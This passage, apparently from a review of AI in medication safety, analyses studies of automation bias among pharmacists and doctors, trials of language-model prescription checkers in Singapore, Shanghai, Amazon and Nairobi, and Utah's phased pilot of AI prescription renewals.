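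### How good does the tool have to be?

A tool can reduce the total number of missed errors even if people become worse at finding the ones it misses. If *s* is the tool's sensitivity, the reviewer's catch rate with the tool is:

*s* × catch rate for flagged errors + (1 − *s*) × catch rate for unflagged errors

For pharmacists given plain advice, this is 0.918*s* + 0.767(1 − *s*). When *s* is above about 30%, the result exceeds the 81.2% they achieved alone. The table applies the same calculation to the medical students. Its last column assumes reviewers stop checking and accept everything the tool accepts.

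| Reviewers | Sensitivity needed, with behaviour as measured | Sensitivity needed if reviewers trust every approval |
|---|---|---|
| Students with prescribing alerts | 41% | 56% |
| Pharmacists with plain advice | 30% | 88% |
| Pharmacists shown uncertainty | No minimum | 84% |

"No minimum" shows how fragile the estimates are. It would mean that even an AI that approved every misfill would help, only because 25 correct decisions in 30 is slightly above 81.2%. The last column is safer to use because it doesn't depend on those 30 decisions.

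False alarms matter as well as sensitivity, because they take time and can lead pharmacists to reject correct vials. With plain advice, pharmacists would reject fewer correct vials than they did alone if the AI wrongly rejected less than about 26% of them. In the trial, the AI wrongly rejected 21%.

### When errors are rare

The first column of sensitivities assumes that people stay as alert as they were in the experiment. In Michigan, almost one vial in four was misfilled and nearly one recommendation in five was wrong, so pharmacists had good reason to keep checking. They would see far fewer mistakes in a working pharmacy.

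Suppose 1% of vials are misfilled and the tool flags 98% of those. Lester and colleagues cite an average of about 1,215 prescriptions a week for a US community pharmacy. At that volume, the tool would wrongly approve about one vial a month. In the trial, each pharmacist saw two wrong approvals in 100 checks.

The next table shows what could happen to 10,000 vials, 100 of them misfilled.

| How pharmacists behave | Misfills they accept |
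|---|---|
| Work alone, as in the trial | 19 |
| Use plain advice, as in the trial | 8 or 9 |
| Accept everything the tool accepts | 10 |
| Also act on only 80% of correct warnings | 22 |

With a tool this sensitive, pharmacists who stopped checking the vials it approves would miss only one or two more misfills. Their response to its warnings matters more. If the tool also wrongly rejected 2% of correct vials, it would produce 198 false warnings and 98 true ones. Pharmacists who got used to dismissing warnings could then catch fewer misfills than they did without the tool. If they accepted every vial it approved, they would have to act on at least 83% of its true warnings to catch as many as before.

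The comparison with working alone is also uncertain, because pharmacists without AI would probably become less alert too if misfills were rare. If their catch rate fell from 81.2% to 60%, a tool would need to flag only 65% of misfills to help, assuming pharmacists never questioned its approvals and still responded to its warnings as they did in the trial.

Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people become worse at detecting automation failures as the automation becomes more accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures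 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The effect was large even though almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so errors don't have to be rare for people to follow them. But neither this experiment nor the Michigan trial compared rare errors with frequent ones. Researchers could make that comparison by giving two groups of pharmacists the same planted errors, with one wrong approval in every 50 checks for one group and one in every 1,000 for the other.

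### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would stop dangerous doses. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors in London treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctors chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure.

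The doctors recorded their own doses first, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written all six recommendations, and two were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase noradrenaline for a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaking heart valves. After seeing each recommendation, the doctors could revise their doses, and they said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

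Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. That is a generous definition of a catch, because doctors asked for one in 40% of all cases before they saw any AI advice. After unsafe advice, they asked in 57% of cases.

Several features of the experiment made the unsafe advice easier to reject. The doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the stopping rate. Doctors already had their own dose to compare with the advice, they were under no time pressure, and the researchers explicitly asked whether they would stop it. On a busy ward, doctors might accept a recommendation 40% above the right dose much more often. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, describes a pilot in which doctors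 agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings, so the ratings were good but open to some dispute.

If dangerous advice were rare, doctors would also stop far more safe recommendations than unsafe ones. If ten in 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the experiment would stop about eight of those and 287 safe ones. Some of the 287 rejections might be reasonable disagreements, because the doctors' own doses varied widely for the same patient. But a hospital could not treat every rejection as a detected error.

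The nurse then tried to talk the doctors out of their decision in one of the two unsafe cases. Two doctors, both junior, changed from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Although junior doctors asked for help much more often than senior ones, the two groups stopped unsafe advice at similar rates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, more training greatly reduced automation bias. The sample is too small to establish how much experience protects against it.

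Imperfect advice can also lead doctors to a better treatment than the one recommended. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care doctors an AI system's recommendations for six complex sepsis decisions. Always following the system would have produced the best treatment 31.8% of the time, but doctors who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. The researchers think that weak advice prompted the doctors to reconsider their own assessment. But the comparison is with always following the system, so it doesn't show that the doctors did better than they would have alone.

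### Wrong answers from language models

Language models can support a wrong answer with an explanation and references. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's answers affected 46 doctors who worked in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw the model's answers with their sources and could change their own. The model, Llama-4 Scout, searched a collection of guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering.

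Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the right answer.

Whether the doctor thought the sources supported the model made a large difference:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
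|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the model | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The researchers did not randomly assign good or bad citations, so these figures don't prove that citations caused doctors to change their minds. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support in the source. The groups for wrong advice are also small.

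A similar problem could easily arise with medicines. In the NHS study, a real reference on the interaction between methotrexate and naproxen could have made the model's bad advice to withhold methotrexate look well supported.

Other trials of language models have had similar results. A review called *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning when a language model was wrong. But diagnosis differs from prescription review, where the pharmacist starts with an order someone has already written. A trial in Singapore used a task closer to prescription review and found that pharmacists' dosing accuracy fell when they used a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent, confident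 prose makes automation bias worse.

### Judging an answer after seeing it

Automation bias can also affect the experts who evaluate a tool. In the NHS medication review study, the clinician could see the model's answer while judging each patient. Normand and colleagues tried to estimate how much this effect, called anchoring, influenced the results.

The clinician agreed with the model in 95.7% of cases on whether a patient needed a change. The researchers ran the model repeatedly and calculated that it would reach the same decision again in only 87.8% of cases. They treated this as the highest agreement to expect from an unbiased reviewer. They attributed the extra 7.9 percentage points, about 22 of the 277 patients, to anchoring and described this as a minimum estimate.

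The reasoning has a weakness, because a reviewer can agree with a model more often than two runs of the model agree with each other. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each patient in each run, and its mistakes are random. Two runs will agree in 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²), but a reviewer who knows the right answers will agree with each run in 95%. By the same calculation, a model whose runs agree in 87.8% of cases could agree with an unbiased reviewer in up to about 93.5%. That leaves a gap of about two points, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

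Anchoring may still have affected the results, but the reruns can't show by how much. A better test would have a second clinician judge the same records without seeing the model's answers. Normand and colleagues had one clinician review many patients in detail, partly because few clinicians had permission to use the data.

### Attempts to make reviewers more careful

A tool can show how uncertain its advice is, as the Michigan software did, so that people know when to check more carefully. Lester and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty chart made pharmacists more cautious in general, which is consistent with their rejecting more of the correct vials that the AI had approved. But when the AI rejected a correct vial, pharmacists who saw the chart were less likely to follow the advice than those who got advice without it, so the chart may also have helped them recognize some bad advice.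 The chart did not slow their decisions either. They took an average of 7.6 seconds in these cases, compared with 9.3 for the other group.

An uncertainty display is useful only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. When a calibrated tool reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models tend to be overconfident. A high confidence score on a wrong dose could make a pharmacist less likely to question the dose.

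LaRocco and colleagues also distinguish two reasons the tool may be uncertain. Sometimes the evidence supports several treatments about equally, and the tool could list them. At other times the tool's data may include too few similar patients, for example when the patient is a very small, elderly woman with poor kidney function. The researchers argue that the tool should then give no recommendation, because even a tentative one could influence the doctor. The 136 US prescribers they surveyed had similar preferences, but the survey did not test whether listing options or withholding a recommendation would help them catch more errors.

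Explanations may not help much if people don't use them when they need them. In the intensive care experiment, doctors looked more at the AI screen after unsafe advice, but they didn't look more at the explanations on it or return more often to the patient's chart or monitor. Most rejected the dose without any visible attempt to find out why the AI had recommended it.

Lyell and colleagues report that training has also had little success, whether it taught people about automation bias, showed them examples of software failure or prompted them to verify advice.

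Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the tool's. This gives them something to compare with the advice, but it doesn't guarantee that they will resist a wrong answer, since the dermatology doctors had also answered first. It can also make people resist good advice. Lester and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed less with an AI when they saw its advice after making their own decision, whether the AI was right or wrong. Deciding first takes time too, because a pharmacist who normally verifies an order in ten seconds would have to work out the dose herself before opening the tool's recommendation.

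## Does a pharmacist with an AI tool catch more than either alone?

In a Singapore test, pharmacists working with a language model found 61% of the planted errors, compared with 46% for pharmacists alone and 51% for the model alone. These differences could have been due to chance. The gain was much larger in a Shanghai test, but the model alone caught every error there, and the pharmacists helped mainly by dismissing false alarms. In both tests, the pharmacists had the model's findings from the start. Hospitals and pharmacies can also use AI to check a person's work afterwards, or to choose which orders a pharmacist reviews.

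### The Singapore test

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues asked six pharmacists from two hospitals to find 91 errors in 40 invented cases. The cases covered 16 specialties and had a median of 13 medication orders each. The researchers adapted the errors from their own hospital's reports, and a panel of experienced pharmacists and doctors decided the correct answers. Four of the six pharmacists had two to five years' experience, and two had more than ten.

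Each pharmacist did one round with the tool and one without, in random order and at least a day apart. Each round had seven or eight new cases and lasted 90 minutes, about 12 minutes a case. In the assisted round, each case came with a review by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic that had outperformed four others in a preliminary comparison. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed a suitable action and posed no significant risk to the patient.

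| Reviewer | Errors found | Objections that were correct | False alarms per 91 errors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51% | 35% | 86 |
| Pharmacists alone | 46% | 52% | 39 |
| Pharmacists with the model | 61% | 57% | 42 |

The first column, labeled accuracy in the paper, is a catch rate because it gives no credit for leaving a correct order alone. The last column is calculated from the other two. By this estimate, the tool helped pharmacists find about 14 more errors and added only about three false alarms.

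The assisted pharmacists' F1 score is 0.59 in the paper's abstract but 0.49 in its results section. F1 combines the share of errors found (recall) with the share of objections that were correct (precision), using the formula 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Putting 0.57 and 0.61 into the formula gives 0.59, which matches the abstract. The same formula gives 0.49 for the pharmacists working alone, but the paper lists 0.45. The researchers may have mixed up two numbers, or averaged separate F1 scores for each case.

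The gain of 15 percentage points could be due to chance. A test comparing all three ways of working gave a p-value of 0.38, so if all three were equally good, differences at least this large would arise 38% of the time. The Shanghai researchers nevertheless later cited the gain as a significant improvement. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a 2026 review, states that the model alone did worse than pharmacists, but the model found slightly more errors than they did and was worse only on false alarms.

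The panel judged that 29 of the 91 errors could cause serious harm. Pharmacists with the tool found 66% of these (about 19), and the model alone found 52% (about 15). According to the abstract, pharmacists with the tool found 1.5 times as many as pharmacists alone, which implies that pharmacists alone found about 13. Pharmacists with the tool did best but still missed about ten of the 29.

If the pharmacists' misses had been unrelated to the model's, both would have missed 26% of the errors (54% × 49%). Pharmacists who accepted every correct warning would then have found 74% instead of 61%. Either the pharmacists and the model tended to miss the same errors, or the pharmacists dismissed some correct warnings. The overall scores are consistent with both explanations.

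The choice of errors also limits what the test can show. Pharmacists had caught and reported the original errors, so the cases probably included few of the errors that pharmacists usually miss, where a tool could help most. Ong and colleagues also didn't compare the model with an ordinary rule-based checker, because such checkers vary so much between hospitals. Some of the improvement may have come from interactions that an ordinary alert would have flagged.

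### Why pharmacists did worse on doses

Wrong doses were the only category in which pharmacists did worse with the tool. They found 52% of these errors alone and 43% with the tool.

Ong and colleagues point out that the model was trained on general text, which may not include current dosing guidelines, and that recommended doses vary between countries and hospitals. A pharmacist who trusted the model could therefore have accepted a dose that was wrong for Singapore. She had the hospital's guidelines available in both rounds but may have consulted them less when she already had the model's answer.

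The researchers had tried giving the models those guidelines by building versions that searched the hospital's drug information before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval improved the other four models, but Claude's score fell from 51% to 49%, so the researchers gave the pharmacists the version without retrieval.

Pharmacists may also have assumed that a dose was fine when the model's review listed an interaction and a missing drug but not that dose, as the medical students did when faulty software raised no alert. Reading the review also took some of the pharmacist's 12 minutes. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing doses on which the model gave wrong advice with doses its review left out.

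The decline could also be due to chance. Even if a third of the 91 errors were wrong doses, a drop of nine percentage points would be only about three errors.

### A larger gain in Shanghai

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had two junior pharmacists review 213 real outpatient prescriptions from late 2025. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other used Qwen3-14B, a small language model running on the hospital's own server. The reviews were retrospective and did not affect treatment. Senior pharmacists had independently judged 62 of the prescriptions unsuitable.

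| Reviewer | Unsuitable prescriptions caught | Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone | 34 of 62 (55%) | 9 of 151 |
| Model alone | 62 of 62 (100%) | 15 of 151 |
| Pharmacists with the model | 61 of 62 (98%) | 5 of 151 |

Pharmacists working with the model did not catch more problems than the model alone. They correctly dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false alarms, but they also dismissed one real problem.

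On doses, the result was the opposite of Singapore's. Pharmacists working alone found five of the 11 wrong doses, and with the tool they found all 11. This is probably because the tool looked up each drug by its code and gave the model the official leaflet, which was also the standard for judging the doses. Without the leaflets, the model's output contained false statements about 42 of the prescriptions, including wrong dosing advice for 19. With them, the number fell to ten, and eight of those errors concerned interactions. Looking up a drug code is also less likely to return irrelevant text than searching documents for relevant passages. The Singapore researchers tried such a search but left it out of the tool they gave their pharmacists.

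The Shanghai prescriptions were much simpler, though, with a median of two drugs. The tool had no access to kidney test results, allergies or previous medicines, so it could not have flagged that a normal dose of co-trimoxazole was too high for the small woman with poor kidney function. None of the prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction. Most of the errors (51 of 67) were drugs that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis.

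The average review took 2.33 minutes without the tool and 1.12 minutes with it. The second figure excludes the 15 to 30 seconds the model took to process each prescription, which the hospital had it do in advance. Pharmacists saved time by not looking up leaflets, but they may also have read the 136 unflagged prescriptions less carefully, which would have done no harm in this test because the model had missed nothing.

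False alarms would also be a bigger problem where errors are rarer. Almost 30% of the Shanghai prescriptions were unsuitable, and about 80% of the model's flags were correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that 35% of its flags would be correct if only 5% of prescriptions were unsuitable.

### Amazon's tool for dosing directions

Amazon Pharmacy has tested AI on the narrower task of preventing errors in medication directions. When a prescription arrives, a technician rewrites the doctor's directions as instructions for the patient, and a pharmacist checks them. A typing mistake can be fatal. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of weekly methotrexate entered as daily.

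Amazon's tool, MEDIC, suggests instructions to the technician and warns her if what she types differs from what the doctor wrote. It works in three steps:

1. Fixed rules expand abbreviations and tidy the doctor's text.
2. A small, early language model labels the parts of the direction, such as the dose, route and frequency.
3. More rules assemble these parts into a sentence and compare them with a drug catalogue.

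MEDIC makes no suggestion if the parts of a direction conflict with the catalogue, as when it says to "apply" a tablet, or if something essential is missing, such as the frequency. This happens in about one case in five.

Much of MEDIC's advantage over other models comes from making no suggestion in difficult cases. On 1,200 test prescriptions, a model trained on 1.5 million past directions made 1.51 times as many errors that would have needed correction as MEDIC did (confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, made 4.38 times as many, and in one case it added a bedtime insulin dose that could have killed the patient. But on the prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion, the model trained on past directions made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. Its overall result was worse because it also answered the difficult cases, with misleadingly high confidence.

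When Amazon replaced its previous software with MEDIC, near misses in the directions fell by 33% (confidence interval 26 to 40%). A near miss is an error that the pharmacist catches and sends back, so the number can fall because technicians make fewer errors or because pharmacists catch a smaller share of them. Suppose technicians used to make 100 errors and pharmacists caught 90. The next table shows two ways for the number caught to fall by a third.

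| | Errors made | Pharmacists catch | Reach the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Fewer errors, equally careful checking | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| Fewer errors, less careful checking | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The better outcome is plausible because MEDIC's suggestions did well in the earlier tests. But the before-and-after comparison had no independent count of the errors pharmacists missed. Technicians also edited adopted suggestions 44.3% less often than before, which could mean the suggestions were better or the technicians read them less critically.

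MEDIC flagged 95.1% of 795 past errors. Pharmacists had already caught all of these errors, so the figure doesn't show how often MEDIC would catch errors that pharmacists miss. Pais and colleagues add that MEDIC performed differently in live use.

The tool compares the typed directions with the doctor's but doesn't judge whether the treatment suits the patient. If a doctor prescribed trimethoprim for the woman on methotrexate, MEDIC could help the technician write clear instructions for taking it without flagging the interaction.

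### Ranking prescriptions by risk

Many hospitals have too few pharmacists to review every prescription, so AI can help by choosing which ones they read. Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning–based clinical decision support system to identify prescriptions*, tested a French tool that combines machine learning with fixed rules. The tool estimates the risk that a prescription contains at least one problem, and the pharmacist then has to identify the problem.

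A serious error could be in a prescription that nobody reads. To measure this risk, Levivien, Cavagna and colleagues (*Assessment of a hybrid decision support system using machine learning*, 2022) had a pharmacist review prescriptions that the tool had classed as low-risk and high-risk. The pharmacist found severe problems in 2.8% of the 107 low-risk prescriptions and 15.3% of the 313 high-risk ones. In everyday use, the tool classed 55% of the hospital's prescriptions as low-risk.

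At these rates, 1,000 prescriptions would include about 84 with a severe problem:

- 69 among the 450 high-risk prescriptions;
- 15 among the 550 low-risk ones.

A pharmacist who read only the high-risk group would see 82% of the prescriptions with severe problems, compared with 45% if she read 450 prescriptions chosen at random. In a hospital that can review only about half its prescriptions, the ranking nearly doubles the number of severe problems she sees. In a hospital that already reviews every prescription, reading only the high-risk group would save more than half the work but leave 15 severe problems unreviewed.

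The estimate of 15 is uncertain because the low-risk rate is based on three prescriptions. That rate's 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 8%, so the true number could be from about five to 44.

Levivien and colleagues report that the tool detected 94% of severe problems, compared with 20% for conventional decision support. The 94% appears to be the share of severe problems in the sample that fell in the high-risk group. Low-risk prescriptions made up a quarter of the sample but 55% of the hospital's prescriptions, so 82% is a better estimate of the detection rate in everyday use.

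Later tools have similar limits. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 review, lists one that found 80% of the prescriptions with errors and had an F1 score of 0.71. Those figures imply that about 64% of its flags were correct, and that a pharmacist who relied on it would miss a fifth of the errors. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) also combined rules with machine learning. They tested their tool on data from outside the setting where they developed it, which matters because prescribing habits and records differ between hospitals.

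A ranking tool can also direct pharmacists to patients whose records may be incomplete. *A machine learning-based clinical predictive tool to identify patients at high risk* (Abdo, Gallay and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool developed in Reims that selects newly admitted patients for medication reconciliation, in which a pharmacist establishes what the patient was taking at home. This process could uncover the 70-year-old man's simvastatin, which a pharmacist would not find by rereading the prescription.

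### Advising clinicians in Nairobi

The largest studies of a language model in routine care involved clinicians rather than pharmacists. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the officer's notes, diagnosis and prescriptions during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no concern, a yellow bell for a less serious concern, which the officer may ignore, and a red alert for a serious problem, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

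*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The researchers, who included staff of Penda and OpenAI, estimate that it prevented a treatment error in one of every 13.9 visits, or 7.2%. These figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error was about 55% without the tool and 48% with it.

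The doctors judged the written record, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes. The 13% also covers more than drug errors, because the reviewers looked for missing advice and follow-up plans too. When GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of records, the reduction was 22%, which is a reason not to rely on one AI model to grade another without a human comparison.

Officers also learned from the tool. The share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. But patients did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

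A randomized trial published in 2026 tested patient outcomes more rigorously. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, according to ReachMD. Epocrates reports that this difference was not significant and that hospital admissions and deaths were similar. It also reports that blinded reviewers judged the AI group's treatment plans to be better.

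The trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. If the groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 more, and allowing for differences between officers would widen it. Relative to the control group's 2.0% failure rate, this ranges from a fall of almost a fifth to a rise of more than a third.

Some benefits also take longer than fourteen days to appear. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to detect a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Treating that child could prevent serious illness later without changing the two-week result. Most primary care patients recover within two weeks anyway, so even a large improvement in prescribing may have little effect on this outcome.

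The tool appeared safe. Experts judged more than 90% of the 1,000 high-severity alerts they reviewed to be safe and appropriate, and the researchers linked no serious adverse event to the tool. Officers should not simply have followed the remaining alerts, which numbered fewer than 100.

### Four ways to divide the work

When the AI goes first, as in Singapore and Shanghai, the pharmacist reviews each order with the tool's findings in front of her. She can catch errors that the tool misses, but she is less likely to look for them. This arrangement can save a lot of time, and the quickest way to save it is to skim the orders the tool has cleared.

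If the pharmacist makes her own decision before seeing the tool's answer, that answer can't make her first check less careful. It may still lead her to withdraw a correct objection, as happened with the dermatology doctors, and comparing the two answers takes extra time.

An AI tool can act as a second reader, checking a decision that someone has already made and interrupting only if it finds a problem. This works best for slips and unusual orders. AHRQ PSNet's *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors* describes a retrospective test of one such tool, MedAware, which learns from past orders. The existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged 79.7% of its alerts clinically valid. A second reader can't catch errors so common that they resemble normal orders, or errors that depend on missing data.

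The warning also has to come early enough. Penda first considered running its check when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda made the tool respond as soon as the officer finished each part of the record. Officers used an earlier version, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits.

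When the AI tool selects which orders the pharmacist reviews, she has more time for each one and can find problems in it that the tool did not identify. However, she cannot catch errors in the orders it does not select.

To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose 100 of 1,000 orders contain errors. The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound orders. A pharmacist working alone catches 60% of errors, whether or not the tool would have flagged them. She acts on 90% of the tool's correct flags, but when she sees its findings before doing her own review, she catches only 40% of the errors it missed. When she correctly objects to an order and then sees that the tool approved it, she withdraws her objection a third of the time. Review times are the Shanghai averages of 2.33 minutes unaided and 1.12 minutes with the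 tool's findings.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 60 | 39 hours |
| AI first | 80 | 19 hours |
| Pharmacist first | 85 | 39 hours, plus comparing 1,000 answers |
| AI as a second reader | 89 | 41 hours |
| AI chooses 170 orders | 72 | 7 hours |

Using the tool as a second reader works best here because the pharmacist gets two chances to catch the errors it flags, and the lack of a flag never makes her own check less careful. But this advantage depends on the pharmacist and the tool making different mistakes. If the tool found only half of the 40 errors she missed, instead of 80%, the total caught would fall from 89 to 78, slightly below the AI-first result.

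The right choice also depends on how much pharmacist time a hospital has. With 39 hours available for these orders, reviewing only the 170 that the AI selects would waste most of that time and miss errors that a full review could catch. With only seven hours, a pharmacist could review about 180 orders without the AI and catch about 11 errors, or review the AI's selection and catch 72.

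## When can human review come after the prescription, or be dropped?

Review can come later if a mistake would do little harm before someone corrects it, and if earlier checks have shown that serious mistakes are rare. Some simple hospital orders may meet the first condition. The best-known attempt to meet the second is in Utah, where an AI system from Doctronic recommends prescription renewals. The plan is for doctors to check every decision before release for the first 250 patients, after release for the next 1,000, and then only a sample. Even if they found no serious error in all 1,250, the true rate could still be about one in 400.

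### Hospital orders that skip the pharmacist

Pharmacists in US hospitals review almost every order before the first dose, except in emergencies. Hospitals could add another exception by letting software release any order that passes a set of fixed rules. The best candidates are drugs with simple dosing and a wide gap between a normal dose and a dangerous one, such as most laxatives. An anticoagulant whose dose depends on kidney function is a poor candidate.

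The Mayo Clinic study by Ojha and colleagues compared such rules with pharmacists' decisions on ten common drugs. Its counts give a rough estimate of what a hospital would miss if it relied on the rules.

| What the rules would do | Orders | Not approved as written by pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Release the order | 7,493 | 105 (1.4%) |
| Hold it for a pharmacist | 5,911 | 166 (2.8%) |

The rules would have exempted 56% of the orders from pharmacist review. Pharmacists objected to those orders half as often as to the rest, a modest difference for rules designed to pick out the safe ones. The 1.4% objection rate includes simple schedule changes and leaves out errors the pharmacists missed, so it doesn't measure harm.

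The main argument for automatic release is that pharmacists rarely find anything in a ten-second check of a laxative order and could spend that time on a riskier drug. Patients would also wait less for simple treatments such as pain relief. The argument against it is that rules can check only what is in the patient's record. In the French study by Levivien and colleagues, a pharmacist found severe problems in 2.8% of the prescriptions that a tool had classed as low-risk. Those were whole prescriptions, often with several drugs, so the rate for a single laxative order should be lower.

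A pharmacist can also review an order after the first dose. If a patient is prescribed a laxative for a week, a check the next morning still comes before most of the doses. The same check would come too late for a drug given as a single injection.

### How the Utah pilot works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, commits the state not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months. It allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

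A renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a US network that holds records of prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
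4. It recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacy receives the renewal, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Because the AI can't change a dose, it is unlikely to cause an overdose like the one in San Francisco. A more likely error is renewing a drug that the patient should now stop or take at a lower dose. For example, the AI could renew a patient's 40 mg of simvastatin after another doctor has added amlodipine, which lowers the maximum recommended dose of simvastatin. To avoid this, the AI would have to find the amlodipine in the pharmacy record or learn about it from the patient.

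Human review becomes less frequent in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets the renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has acted |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In every phase, the AI has to pass complex cases to a doctor, and patients can ask for one. The agreement lists measures for judging each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI. But it doesn't say how often they must agree before Doctronic can move to the next phase, so the decision depends largely on the state's judgment.

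### What the reviewing doctors found

The state published results after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a lab result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of them and too cautious in 31%. The next table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

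| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 |
| All | 1,000 | 848 | 152 |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%, and the 91% applies only to recommended renewals. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports Doctronic's claim that, in a study from before the pilot, its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Those cases were not prescription renewals, and both of the company's founders are among the study's authors.

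The 65 disputed renewals matter most for the later phases, when renewals like these would go out before a doctor saw them. If doctors then reviewed a 5–10% sample, they would see only about three to seven of the 65. But a doctor wanting a blood test doesn't mean the renewal would have harmed the patient. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic's analyses had rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely.

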